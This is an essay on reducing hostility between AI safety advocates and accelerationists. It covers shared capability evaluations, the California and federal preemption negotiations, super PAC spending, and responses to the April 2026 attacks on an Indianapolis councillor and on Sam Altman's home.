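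Their other answer is to measure AI capabilities. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) introduced CRUX, a project that gives AI agents long, messy tasks from real life. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the researchers recorded their predictions before the agents ran, and Coefficient Giving is again among the funders. In the second study, agents wrote AI research papers, and judges who had worked on the same questions rejected them. The joint article had promised that its two sides would build such measures together, but nobody from *AI 2027* helped write the founding paper. Adding one or two of them and an accelerationist would take very little effort and would make CRUX a proper adversarial collaboration.

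One practical problem in the dispute over self-improvement is that nobody has agreed on what would count as self-improvement. In his keynote, Narayanan described a range from an AI that automatically tries out small adjustments, which he regards as nothing new, to one that replaces the creativity of the entire worldwide research community. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect progress along that range to become very fast, but without a sudden break at any point. Without a written threshold, one side will announce that self-improvement has arrived and the other will say that it hasn't. A good threshold would also separate two claims that Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought distinguishes in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He takes METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Narayanan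 mostly disputes the second claim.

The other problem is access to the evidence. Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the part METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, noted that the company was days away from selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the findings very seriously but also regretted the redaction. The joint article had called for this kind of information to flow quickly out of the companies. Both sides could therefore ask Anthropic, in a joint letter, to show the redacted pages in confidence to two reviewers, one chosen by Lifland's group and one by Narayanan and Kapoor. The reviewers would publish only whether the evidence supports METR's estimate. If Sacks or somebody he trusts named a third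 reviewer, people who think the alarm is a sales pitch might also accept the answer.

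## Negotiate where interests conflict

Better evidence can narrow disagreements about forecasts, but the two camps also have conflicting interests. If Congress overrides state AI laws, safety advocates lose most of the binding rules they have won in the United States, and if it doesn't, accelerationists may face different rules in every state. Both camps have also spent heavily on elections, where only one candidate can win each seat.

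According to realistic conflict theory, hostility comes from this kind of competition. Groups that compete for something only one of them can have, such as land, money or power, come to dislike and stereotype each other, even if they had no quarrel before. Under the same theory, finding a goal that both groups want and neither can reach alone may reduce the hostility.

### The boys at Robbers Cave

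The theory's most famous evidence comes from a summer camp that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues ran in 1954 at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. The 22 boys, all about eleven, were strangers from similar, stable homes, so their backgrounds would not explain a feud. Sherif's team kept them in two separate groups for about a week, and the groups named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles.

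Then the staff announced a tournament, with a trophy, medals and pocket knives for the winners and nothing for the losers. The Eagles burned the Rattlers' flag, the Rattlers raided the Eagles' cabin, and the two groups didn't want to eat in the same room. Shared meals and films didn't help, and the boys threw food at each other. A series of problems that the two groups had to solve together did help. The boys searched for a fault in the camp's water supply, which the staff had blocked, pooled their money to rent a film, and pulled a stalled truck with a rope. By the end, most of them wanted to ride home on one bus.

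Sherif's study had only two groups and no comparison group. The psychologist Gina Perry went through his papers for *The Lost Boys* (2018) and concluded that the staff had stoked the conflict. She also described a similar experiment that Sherif had started in New York State a year before this study and then abandoned. The boys there had made friends before the staff divided them into groups. The staff played tricks on each group, hoping it would blame the other, but the boys came to suspect the adults and stayed friendly.

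So competition doesn't always produce hostility, and people who already know each other may resist becoming hostile. This is mildly encouraging for the AI camps, because many of their members have worked together.

The camps may share a problem like the broken water supply at Robbers Cave. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that commentators on both the safety and innovation sides then said Congress needed to pass proper rules. Accelerationists don't want officials to improvise bans on products, and safety advocates don't want protection from catastrophe to depend on improvisation. But unlike moving the truck at Robbers Cave, passing a law on AI would require each camp to give something up.

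### Two California bills

California has tried to regulate frontier AI twice, both times with a bill by state senator Scott Wiener and under the same governor. SB 1047 caused a bitter fight in 2024, and the governor vetoed it. SB 53 became law a year later with much less conflict.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose models cost over $100 million to train | Those training models of similar size, with the main duties only above $500 million in revenue |
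| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and be able to shut the model down | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | Usually 15 days |
| Penalties | Lawsuits by the state, with fines tied to the cost of training | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Large AI companies | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic warmed to it after amendments | Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI and Meta accepted it |

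The biggest change from SB 1047 to SB 53 was in the text. SB 1047 would have made companies answer for how careful they had been, so a court might have judged their engineering. SB 53 mostly requires them to write down what they do and report what goes wrong, which the biggest companies were largely doing already. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

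The process changed too. After his veto, Newsom sought advice from a group of academics whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's report in June 2025 favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow it.

The new text and process also split the old opposition. In 2024, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had been on the same side as most of the large AI companies and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. A year later, the large companies had little reason to join the opposition.

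The changes came together, so it is hard to say how much each one mattered. New York's RAISE Act is a reason not to credit the text alone. Leicht wrote in *The Night Before Preemption* that people generally saw that bill as reasonable and moderate too, yet Leading the Future made its author, Alex Bores, its first target.

SB 53 also had critics. In October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed the bill, Sacks accused Anthropic of scaring the public and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. This was a weak complaint about SB 53, whose main duties don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue, but a stronger one about fifty states each writing their own version. The Foundation for American Innovation commentary described the law as mostly harmless and good in many ways. Leicht observed in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that accelerationists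 ultimately shrugged and accepted the law.

A bill that requires less will usually cause less anger, but safety advocates can fairly ask whether the result is worth having. Bullock points out that xAI, Musk's AI company, complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its safety practices in general terms, and that California can do little about it.

### The grand bargain

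The larger conflict is over federal preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. The moratorium, first proposed for ten years and later cut to five, offered no federal rules in return.

That autumn Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposed that Congress pass safety rules for frontier AI and in exchange override some state laws. His proposal became the "grand bargain" that guests discussed at The Curve. Leicht supported the idea but thought that making SB 53 national, as Ball proposed, offered safety advocates too little. He thought they would need something like light testing before release, and that in return they should stop attaching other causes to the bill.

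His main argument was that both camps were about to lose influence to people who care more about jobs and child safety, so they should settle while they still could. Many safety advocates thought time was on their side. They had just won 99–1, and AI was getting less popular. The offers that followed suggest they had a point:

- **December 2025:** The White House, Senator Ted Cruz and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise pushed a preemption proposal. People familiar with it called it "a long shot" and "dead", according to GigaLaw's *White House Plan to Block States' AI Laws Called Likely to Fail* (2025).
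- **March 2026:** A White House framework would have stopped states from regulating AI development, while leaving them general laws such as those against fraud, as Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* explains. Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) welcomed it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, objected that it replaced the most important state laws with "essentially nothing".
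- **June 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft Great American AI Act. It would block state laws "specifically regulating" AI development for three years. In return, companies would publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to licensed auditors, and CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, would get $100 million a year.
- **September 2026:** Senate negotiators had a draft that would override state laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

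In a little over a year, what safety advocates were offered in exchange for preemption went from nothing to a federal power to stop a release. None of these offers became law, so advocates who waited were offered better terms but still have no national rules.

### Why each side feared being cheated

Safety advocates worry about timing because preemption can start the day a law passes, while the federal replacement needs test methods and qualified auditors that don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) called this the real hazard of the House draft, because state laws could be gone for years before anything replaced them.

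They also worry about how many state laws courts would strike down. Bullock would happily trade the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois for stronger federal ones, and thinks most of the safety camp would accept that. But he expects judges to read "specifically regulating" more broadly, which would also block child safety laws and, more importantly, whatever states might pass from 2027 to 2029. He calls the draft the best federal framework anyone has proposed, but considers it a net loss as written.

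Accelerationists have the opposite worry, that Congress will add provisions for other groups' causes to a narrow bill. In June 2026, officials were gauging support for a package that paired preemption with rules on children's online safety. Loesel (2026), in *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption*, warned that this would trade free expression for free markets. The expiry date is also a disadvantage for accelerationists, because if preemption ended after three years and the federal rules stayed, companies would have to follow both state and federal rules.

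Anthropic's part in the Senate negotiations deepened the suspicion that it writes its own rules. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* relayed a Punchbowl report that a deal was close until disagreements with the company put it on hold. Anthropic wanted companies to have to disclose risks publicly, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions. That objection is easy to understand, because an injunction could force a company to withdraw a model.

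### The super PAC fight

While negotiators argued over terms, the two camps competed for seats through super PACs, political funds that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook. Public First, which started some months later to counter it, wants stronger safeguards. Stan reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each. Sledge reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that none of the money went to elections.

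The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores, who was running for Congress in New York's 12th District. Stan's total for the race is slightly higher than Sledge's, with Leading the Future spending over $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spending about $15 million for him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so accelerationists helped defeat one advocate of AI regulation but another won.

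After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge's analysis, published five days before the election, found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either network lost. Leading the Future began with about $100 million and ended with just over $20 million. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

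The spending may have hardened the camps, but this is harder to establish because nobody surveyed them before and after. Leicht thought the attack on Bores had persuaded the fund's opponents that the fund wouldn't negotiate in good faith. The tone was certainly poor. Leading the Future called a major safety organisation "the Germans" because of an inaccurate location label on X, and a key figure behind the safety network compared a vote for preemption to a vote for the Iraq War. These examples come from campaigners, so they are weak evidence about ordinary members.

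Leicht also noticed that Leading the Future had started to accept the need for a federal framework in late 2025. He suspected that political realities had changed, and thought the rival fund gave accelerationists a clearer reason to calm down. Spending may therefore have made each camp angrier while also making a deal more attractive.

### Where the bargain stands in December 2026

By 29 September the Senate talks were at a standstill, according to Cruz and his Democratic counterpart, Amy Klobuchar, in Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Cruz said that committee work would have to wait for the session after the election. Then Democrats won in places where they hadn't won Senate races for decades. Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) released a letter on 19 November saying that the party could hold as many as 56 seats. He asked the next majority leader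 for a plan that included outside evaluation of AI systems, and suggested considering a ban on self-improving AI. A day later, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026) described Democrats debating how to set up guardrails in the next Congress, which suggests that few of them expect this one to act.

This partly refutes Leicht, who saw no obvious way for frontier safety to become a popular cause. But he also said that a partisan bill was unlikely to become law after the midterms, and that still looks right. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, so 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans, and Trump could veto the bill. Safety advocates will still have to negotiate in January, though with more bargaining power.

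### How to negotiate a deal

**1. List what each camp would trade.** Each camp's negotiators privately divide 100 points among the disputed terms, according to how much they care about getting their way on each. **The figures below are invented.**

| Term | Safety camp | Accelerationists |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the largest developers need outside audits | 50 | 15 |
| Whether incident reports are public | 30 | 10 |
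| Whether one federal law replaces state frontier laws | 15 | 45 |
| Whether small companies are exempt | 5 | 30 |

If the camps met halfway on every term, each would get 50 points. If the safety camp won on audits and public reports while accelerationists won on preemption and small companies, the safety camp would get 80 and accelerationists 75. Both do better with the trade because they care most about different things. Negotiators can bluff by claiming to care about a term they would happily give up. A mediator who sees both camps' priorities and reveals neither can reduce the temptation to bluff, but not remove it.

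The negotiators could name the three state safety laws in the bill as the only ones that would go. Bullock thinks most of the safety camp would accept this swap, and proposing it would let accelerationists find out whether he is right. Accelerationists may want more laws to go, in which case they would need to offer a separate concession for each.

**3. Start with terms that outsiders can check.** Outsiders can check whether a company published its framework, reported an incident on time or let an auditor in. If an agreement depends on whether a model is "safe" or a rule is "burdensome", which is hard to check, each side can easily accuse the other of cheating.

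**4. Tie preemption to the replacement.** Suppose preemption starts at once and lasts three years, but the government needs two years to license auditors. The safety camp would get one year of audits in exchange for three years without state laws. The bill could instead keep existing state laws in force until the largest developers have each undergone a federal audit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* suggests that the government do the checking itself until a private market exists, which would shorten the wait. Accelerationists will fear that a slow agency could delay preemption forever, so they could ask for a one-year freeze on new state frontier laws in the meantime.

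**5. Negotiators should set a review date and decide what happens if Congress doesn't act by then.** The House draft sets it at three years, which is a long time in AI, so two might be better. Preemption and the federal duties should expire together. If only one expired, the camp that kept its half would have a reason to block the renewal.

**6. Stop punishing people for agreeing.** Each super PAC could promise publicly not to spend against lawmakers for supporting the deal. Anyone could check the election filings to see whether it kept that promise, and keeping it would cost less than another race like the one in New York.

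### When a deal divides a camp

An agreement between the camps can cause conflict within one of them. Leicht expected that safety groups would face a backlash from their allies if they showed willingness to negotiate and the deal then collapsed. He advised starting negotiations in private, and suggested that groups with the most to lose could voice mild reservations in public while quietly telling congressional offices that they wouldn't fight the bill.

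That is poor advice for reducing hostility, though it might get a bill passed. Members will trust their leaders less if they discover that the leaders were only pretending to object, and each camp already suspects the other of secret coordination. Negotiators can keep their offers private and still announce that they are talking and who is taking part.

A revolt is most likely when negotiators give up something that matters to people who aren't in the negotiations. According to Bullock, the House draft would almost certainly block a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and might block state rules on chatbots for children. Child safety groups helped defeat the moratorium, and they would have good reason to feel betrayed if safety advocates traded those laws for audits of frontier models. Negotiators should show allies which laws a deal would affect before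 agreeing to it.

Years of harsh language make members more likely to revolt against a compromise. A safety group that has told its donors that accelerationists are gambling with their lives will struggle to explain a joint press conference. Some members of each camp will reject any deal, either because they want AI development to stop or because they think AI needs no special rules. Losing them may be unavoidable, but disagreement within each camp over a compromise can also help, because some people will find allies on the other side.

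The House draft shows how such negotiations can go. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it. But many of the objections concerned particular clauses, which the sponsors could rewrite, and Trahan's office signalled that it might strengthen the whistleblower and audit provisions. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that on 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a new bill aimed only at the most advanced models, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors.

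## Respond to threats, violence and dehumanising talk

Negotiators need to feel safe enough to meet, and two attacks in April 2026 made that harder. Someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and four days later a man threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Within days the camps were arguing about who had inspired the firebombing.

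### What happened in April 2026

Just before 1 a.m. on 6 April, someone fired 13 rounds at the front door of the home of Ron Gibson, a member of the Indianapolis City-County Council. He and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. A note on the doorstep read "No Data Centers", according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026). Gibson said he still supported the data center project. CBS News reported that police called the shooting "an isolated, targeted incident" but had not identified a suspect.

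In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) gives the government's account of the second attack. At about 3:37 a.m. on Friday 10 April, Villalobos wrote, a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters and hit the glass doors with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

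Police found kerosene, incendiary devices and a three-part document on him. In the first part, "Your Last Warning", he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that someone who urges others to kill must lead by example. He also listed the names and apparent addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. The second part was about "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived.

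Federal prosecutors charged the man with trying to destroy property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which legally includes firebombs. State prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, and he pleaded not guilty. In July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), and the court set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

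The document strongly suggests that fear of AI was part of his motive. It doesn't show how much of that fear came from the safety camp's publications and how much from illness, and both may have contributed. The US attorney was also careful about motive, promising to treat the case as domestic terrorism only if the evidence showed that the defendant meant to change policy (U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026)).

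Much less is known about the Indianapolis shooting. The note suggests a local dispute over a building, and residents who oppose data centres mostly complain about electricity bills and noise. In one year, the Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton group that tracks political violence, counted at least six cases of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Attributing both attacks to "doomers" assumes a link that police have not reported.

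### How the camps reacted

Safety groups condemned the firebombing quickly. On the day it happened, Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). He said nothing about AI policy. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, had more to explain because the suspect had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI said that he had posted 34 messages, none explicitly calling for violence, and that moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. He had held no role in the group and attended none of its events.

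Some accelerationists blamed the whole safety camp anyway. Sriram Krishnan, who was still at the White House and had exchanged thoughtful posts with safety advocates the previous autumn, wrote that the "doomers" should look hard at what they had "helped incite". Garry Tan went further in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, calling the suspect a "PauseAI member" and the attack "the predictable endpoint of an ideology backed by billions". PauseAI disputes that the suspect was a member, and posting on an open server is weak evidence of membership.

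Altman was calmer than some of his defenders. He asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" and wrote that fear about AI "is justified" (Axios, *The three realities of AI*). He had called an article published a few days earlier "incendiary", but later said he regretted the word and that it had been a tough day (The AI Daily Brief). Critics pointed out that Altman and other executives had themselves warned of mass unemployment and destruction.

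Some posts were much worse. Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, collected taunts from people who asked why safety advocates didn't bomb a data centre if they believed their own warnings. He also described an Instagram comment section where people with no apparent connection to AI safety more or less cheered the attack on. When police arrested two people over possible gunfire near Altman's home that Sunday, a local news site reported an apparent second attack. OpenAI said the next day that the incident had nothing to do with Altman, according to Fox News.

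Nobody appears to have surveyed either camp before and after the attacks, so it is hard to say whether these responses calmed people. The condemnations didn't stop the blame. Krishnan's post probably did some harm, because thousands of peaceful people learned from it that a leading official held them partly responsible for an attempted murder.

### Whether warnings invite violence

Critics of the safety camp's rhetoric argue that if a few people are about to kill everyone, stopping them by force would save billions of lives, so someone who believes this and only writes op-eds must be either insincere or on the way to violence. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) makes a milder case for toning down the language. Its first examples are lines from a documentary trailer featuring tech industry figures.

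Eliezer Yudkowsky's answer is that the arithmetic is wrong even if the danger is real. Yudkowsky, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere, so a ban has to cover the whole world.
2. Stopping one executive or company changes very little, because rivals would hire the staff and buy the chips.
3. Shutting down 5% of AI research wouldn't save 5% of humanity. Everyone would die slightly later.
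4. Only states, enforcing a treaty with force that people can predict and avoid, could stop development. Violence by individuals loses the sympathy of the public and politicians, who would have to pass the law.

He compares violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which wouldn't work no matter how sure the parent was of the diagnosis. He also objects that a belief isn't false just because a violent person could use it.

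This is a good answer to the taunts but a weaker safeguard, partly because the third step allows for a small delay, and some people in the safety camp think that extra time is extremely valuable. It also can't do much to dissuade someone in a psychotic state. So a condemnation shouldn't rest only on the claim that violence fails. Mowshowitz says that people stress this point because nearly everyone already agrees that violence is immoral. That is fair, but a condemnation can make both points in a few words.

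The arithmetic would also justify violence against AI's opponents. If faster AI would save millions of patients, then anyone who delays it is causing deaths, and Mowshowitz reports that some accelerationists have called for violence on this ground. But a rule against describing enormous stakes would keep both camps from making their main arguments.

Mowshowitz proposes a narrower rule. He wants safety advocates to stop calling people "murderers" or "evil", and to stop saying that the labs brought an attack on themselves, even if they think it is true. He thinks people who believe "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" can still say it, because it describes cause and effect and doesn't assign moral blame.

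The essay *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* makes a related complaint about describing groups as enemies. It argues that people who expect a rival to destroy them stop looking for deals that would benefit both sides. Repeating that two groups hate each other can therefore help make it true, even if the speaker is sincere. Its main example is a post in which Yudkowsky told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that AI company leaders would, if they could, "discard you like used toilet paper".

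Several commenters disagreed. One wrote that a group under attack can lose by failing to notice that it has an enemy. Another said that people plan international summits assuming Altman and Amodei can work together, and that politeness about their relationship would mislead the planners. A third said that people who insist on building something likely to destroy humanity are enemies. The best reply was that a speaker can demand that someone stop doing something without telling them they are the kind of person who does evil, and that people who accept that description may act on it.

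There is little direct evidence on whether warnings about AI make anyone more violent. The closest evidence is from the megastudy, in which a video about collapsing democracies raised support for partisan violence by 2.3 points, so alarming material can backfire. Researchers could test this for AI by randomly showing people one of three messages: a plain warning of extinction, the same warning with a sentence rejecting violence, or a version that calls AI executives murderers. Detecting a 2.3-point difference would take between one and two thousand people per message. A sample that large is feasible with the general public, who are also the people most likely to see these warnings without the safety camp's long-standing arguments against violence.

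Until someone runs that test, the sensible policy is for safety advocates to state the danger as strongly as they believe it, without judging people's characters. Accelerationists who think delay will lead to deaths should do the same.

### Ugly talk and action online

The study of 25 Reddit forums described earlier also has evidence on whether the people who write abuse are the ones who act. Zhang and colleagues searched all the posts for words linked to 46 known anti-AI tools and tactics, which left 23,913 candidates. They used GPT-5.4-mini to classify each one as an action if its writer proposed, announced, seriously discussed or asked how to take a concrete step against AI. The model classified 3,312 as actions, and its labels closely matched those of human coders on a sample of 378.

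In the forums devoted to the dispute, more than half of the actions were aimed at machines. The commonest was image cloaking, which subtly alters a picture so that AI models learn the wrong thing from it. Harassment or pressure against people was rare:

| Forums | Actions found | Harassment or pressure | Posts among these with a concrete act or proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI | 161 | 12 (7.5%) | 5 |
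| Anti-AI | About 1,200 | 13 (1.1%) | 5 |

The percentages misleadingly make the pro-AI forums look seven times worse. They are shares of *anti-AI* actions, which pro-AI forums have little reason to discuss, and seven of those forums' 12 posts describe harassment that the writers said they had received from the other side. That leaves five posts on each side, too few to rank the camps. In these posts, people suggested or described actions such as reporting opponents to Reddit's administrators, organising votes against them or flagging AI images as spam. There was probably more harassment than this, because the search missed most actions that don't involve a named tool. The coding scheme also had no category for threats of violence.

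People who posted about actions were more likely than others to have posted something toxic (27.4% compared with 11.4%), mostly because they posted more often and because some forums are more toxic than others. Among people with similar posting habits in the same forum, those who discussed actions were less likely to have posted something toxic. Actions such as cloaking a drawing are very different from throwing a firebomb, so this is only a hint about violent people, but it is consistent with PauseAI's account of the suspect, whose 34 messages led to one warning. Moderators who look only for rude posts may miss someone dangerous.

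The attacks don't seem to have made these forums much angrier. Between 26.7% and 35.2% of posts were toxic in every month from 2024 until the data end in June 2026, including April 2026.

### A joint message from rivals

In 2020 Spencer Cox, a Republican, and Chris Peterson, a Democrat, ran against each other for governor of Utah. They filmed adverts together in which they said people could disagree without hating each other, and both promised to respect the result. The megastudy tested their video as one of its 25 treatments. It reduced dislike of the other party and support for undemocratic practices, but by less than the best treatments for each, which achieved reductions of 10.5 and 5.8 points respectively.

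The video was about accepting an election result, so it is only indirect evidence about violence. Even the megastudy's best treatment lowered support for partisan violence by just 2.8 points. A joint message is unlikely to stop a determined attacker, but it might prevent the blame that follows an attack, because a statement from both camps makes it harder to claim that one of them secretly approves.

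After the firebombing, each organisation published its own statement, and readers who distrusted the organisation could dismiss it. A joint message would work best if the speakers agreed the words in advance, when everyone was calm. Suppose Krishnan and Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, had a text ready. Covarrubias said three days after the attack that preventing radicalisation had to be an "ongoing effort", so he might well have agreed. The text could be three sentences long:

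> We disagree about how dangerous AI is. Violence and threats against anyone in this argument are wrong, and they help neither of us. If you know of someone planning an attack, tell the police now.

The accelerationist speaker gives up the chance to blame the safety camp, and the safety advocate the chance to add a paragraph about why people are afraid.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Leaders' statements compete for attention with whatever a social media feed shows first. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues built a browser extension that reordered people's feeds on X as the pages loaded, without the platform's help. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign,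 the extension moved these posts down some participants' feeds and showed others more of them.

The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans. Those who saw fewer hostile posts felt a little over 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale than a comparison group did, and those who saw more felt a little over 2 points colder. The effect was similar for both parties. The team estimated that it was about as large as three years of change in Americans' feelings towards the other party.

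That is less than half the average effect of a one-off treatment. But a reordered feed keeps working for as long as people use it, whereas someone who watches a friendly video goes back to the same angry feed. Ten days is too short to tell whether the benefit would grow or level off. Reordering feeds is also one of the few remedies that could reach many onlookers in the days after an attack.

Adapting it to the AI camps would require a definition of hostility. A model told to demote alarming posts would also demote honest warnings about extinction, and accelerationists would be right to worry about one that demoted every complaint about safety rules. The instructions should target threats, insults and accusations of bad faith made without evidence, from either camp. Two people from each camp could label the same 200 posts, compare their labels with the model's, and publish the instructions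 along with the disagreements. The extension should be voluntary, since one that X or the White House imposed would look like censorship.

A 2-point change is too small to detect reliably among the camps' own members, so organisers could instead check whether users of the extension post fewer insults.

### What to do when it happens again

Much of this checklist comes from things that people did well or badly in 2025 and 2026.

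1. **Prepare early.** Groups should know whom to call at the organisations most likely to be attacked, including opponents. PauseAI US requires its volunteers to sign an agreement to avoid violence and obey the law.

2. **Report your own side's dangerous people.** In 2025 a former leader of Stop AI, a separate protest group, disappeared after suggesting that he might turn violent against OpenAI. The writer of *You can't trust violence*, who opposes the AI companies' plans, phoned them to warn their security teams. Stop AI alerted the companies too. It also told the missing man publicly that he hadn't "crossed a line you can't come back from", according to *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. That was wise, because someone who thinks he has nothing left to lose is more dangerous.

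3. **Condemn the attack at once, and briefly.** Aguirre's statement is a good model. PauseAI was right to set out its connection to the suspect in detail, but its statement also made the case for its own movement and accused its critics of opportunism. Those points could have waited a week.

4. **Say only what is known.** Nobody should announce a motive or a membership from a username. Groups should also preserve evidence. A PauseAI moderator began deleting the suspect's messages as part of a routine ban, and colleagues stopped the deletion when they realised that investigators might need them.

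5. **Don't blame the whole camp.** After an attack on an AI executive, this is mainly a job for accelerationists, who can ask their followers to stop the taunts. The roles can easily reverse. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, said that same week that an investor had called for violence against him. Safety advocates should not treat that as the true face of accelerationism.

6. **Don't spread addresses.** The local news site that reported a second attack on Altman's home printed the address and a picture of the house, according to posts that Mowshowitz quotes.

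7. **Take back careless words quickly.** Altman did so within days, and it cost him very little.

8. **Keep meeting.** Groups may need to move a dinner or hire a guard, but cancelling a joint project tells its members that the attacker has changed what they are allowed to do. The Boston abortion talks began because of a shooting. Someone from each camp should also phone an opponent that day, before either of them has read much of what people are posting.
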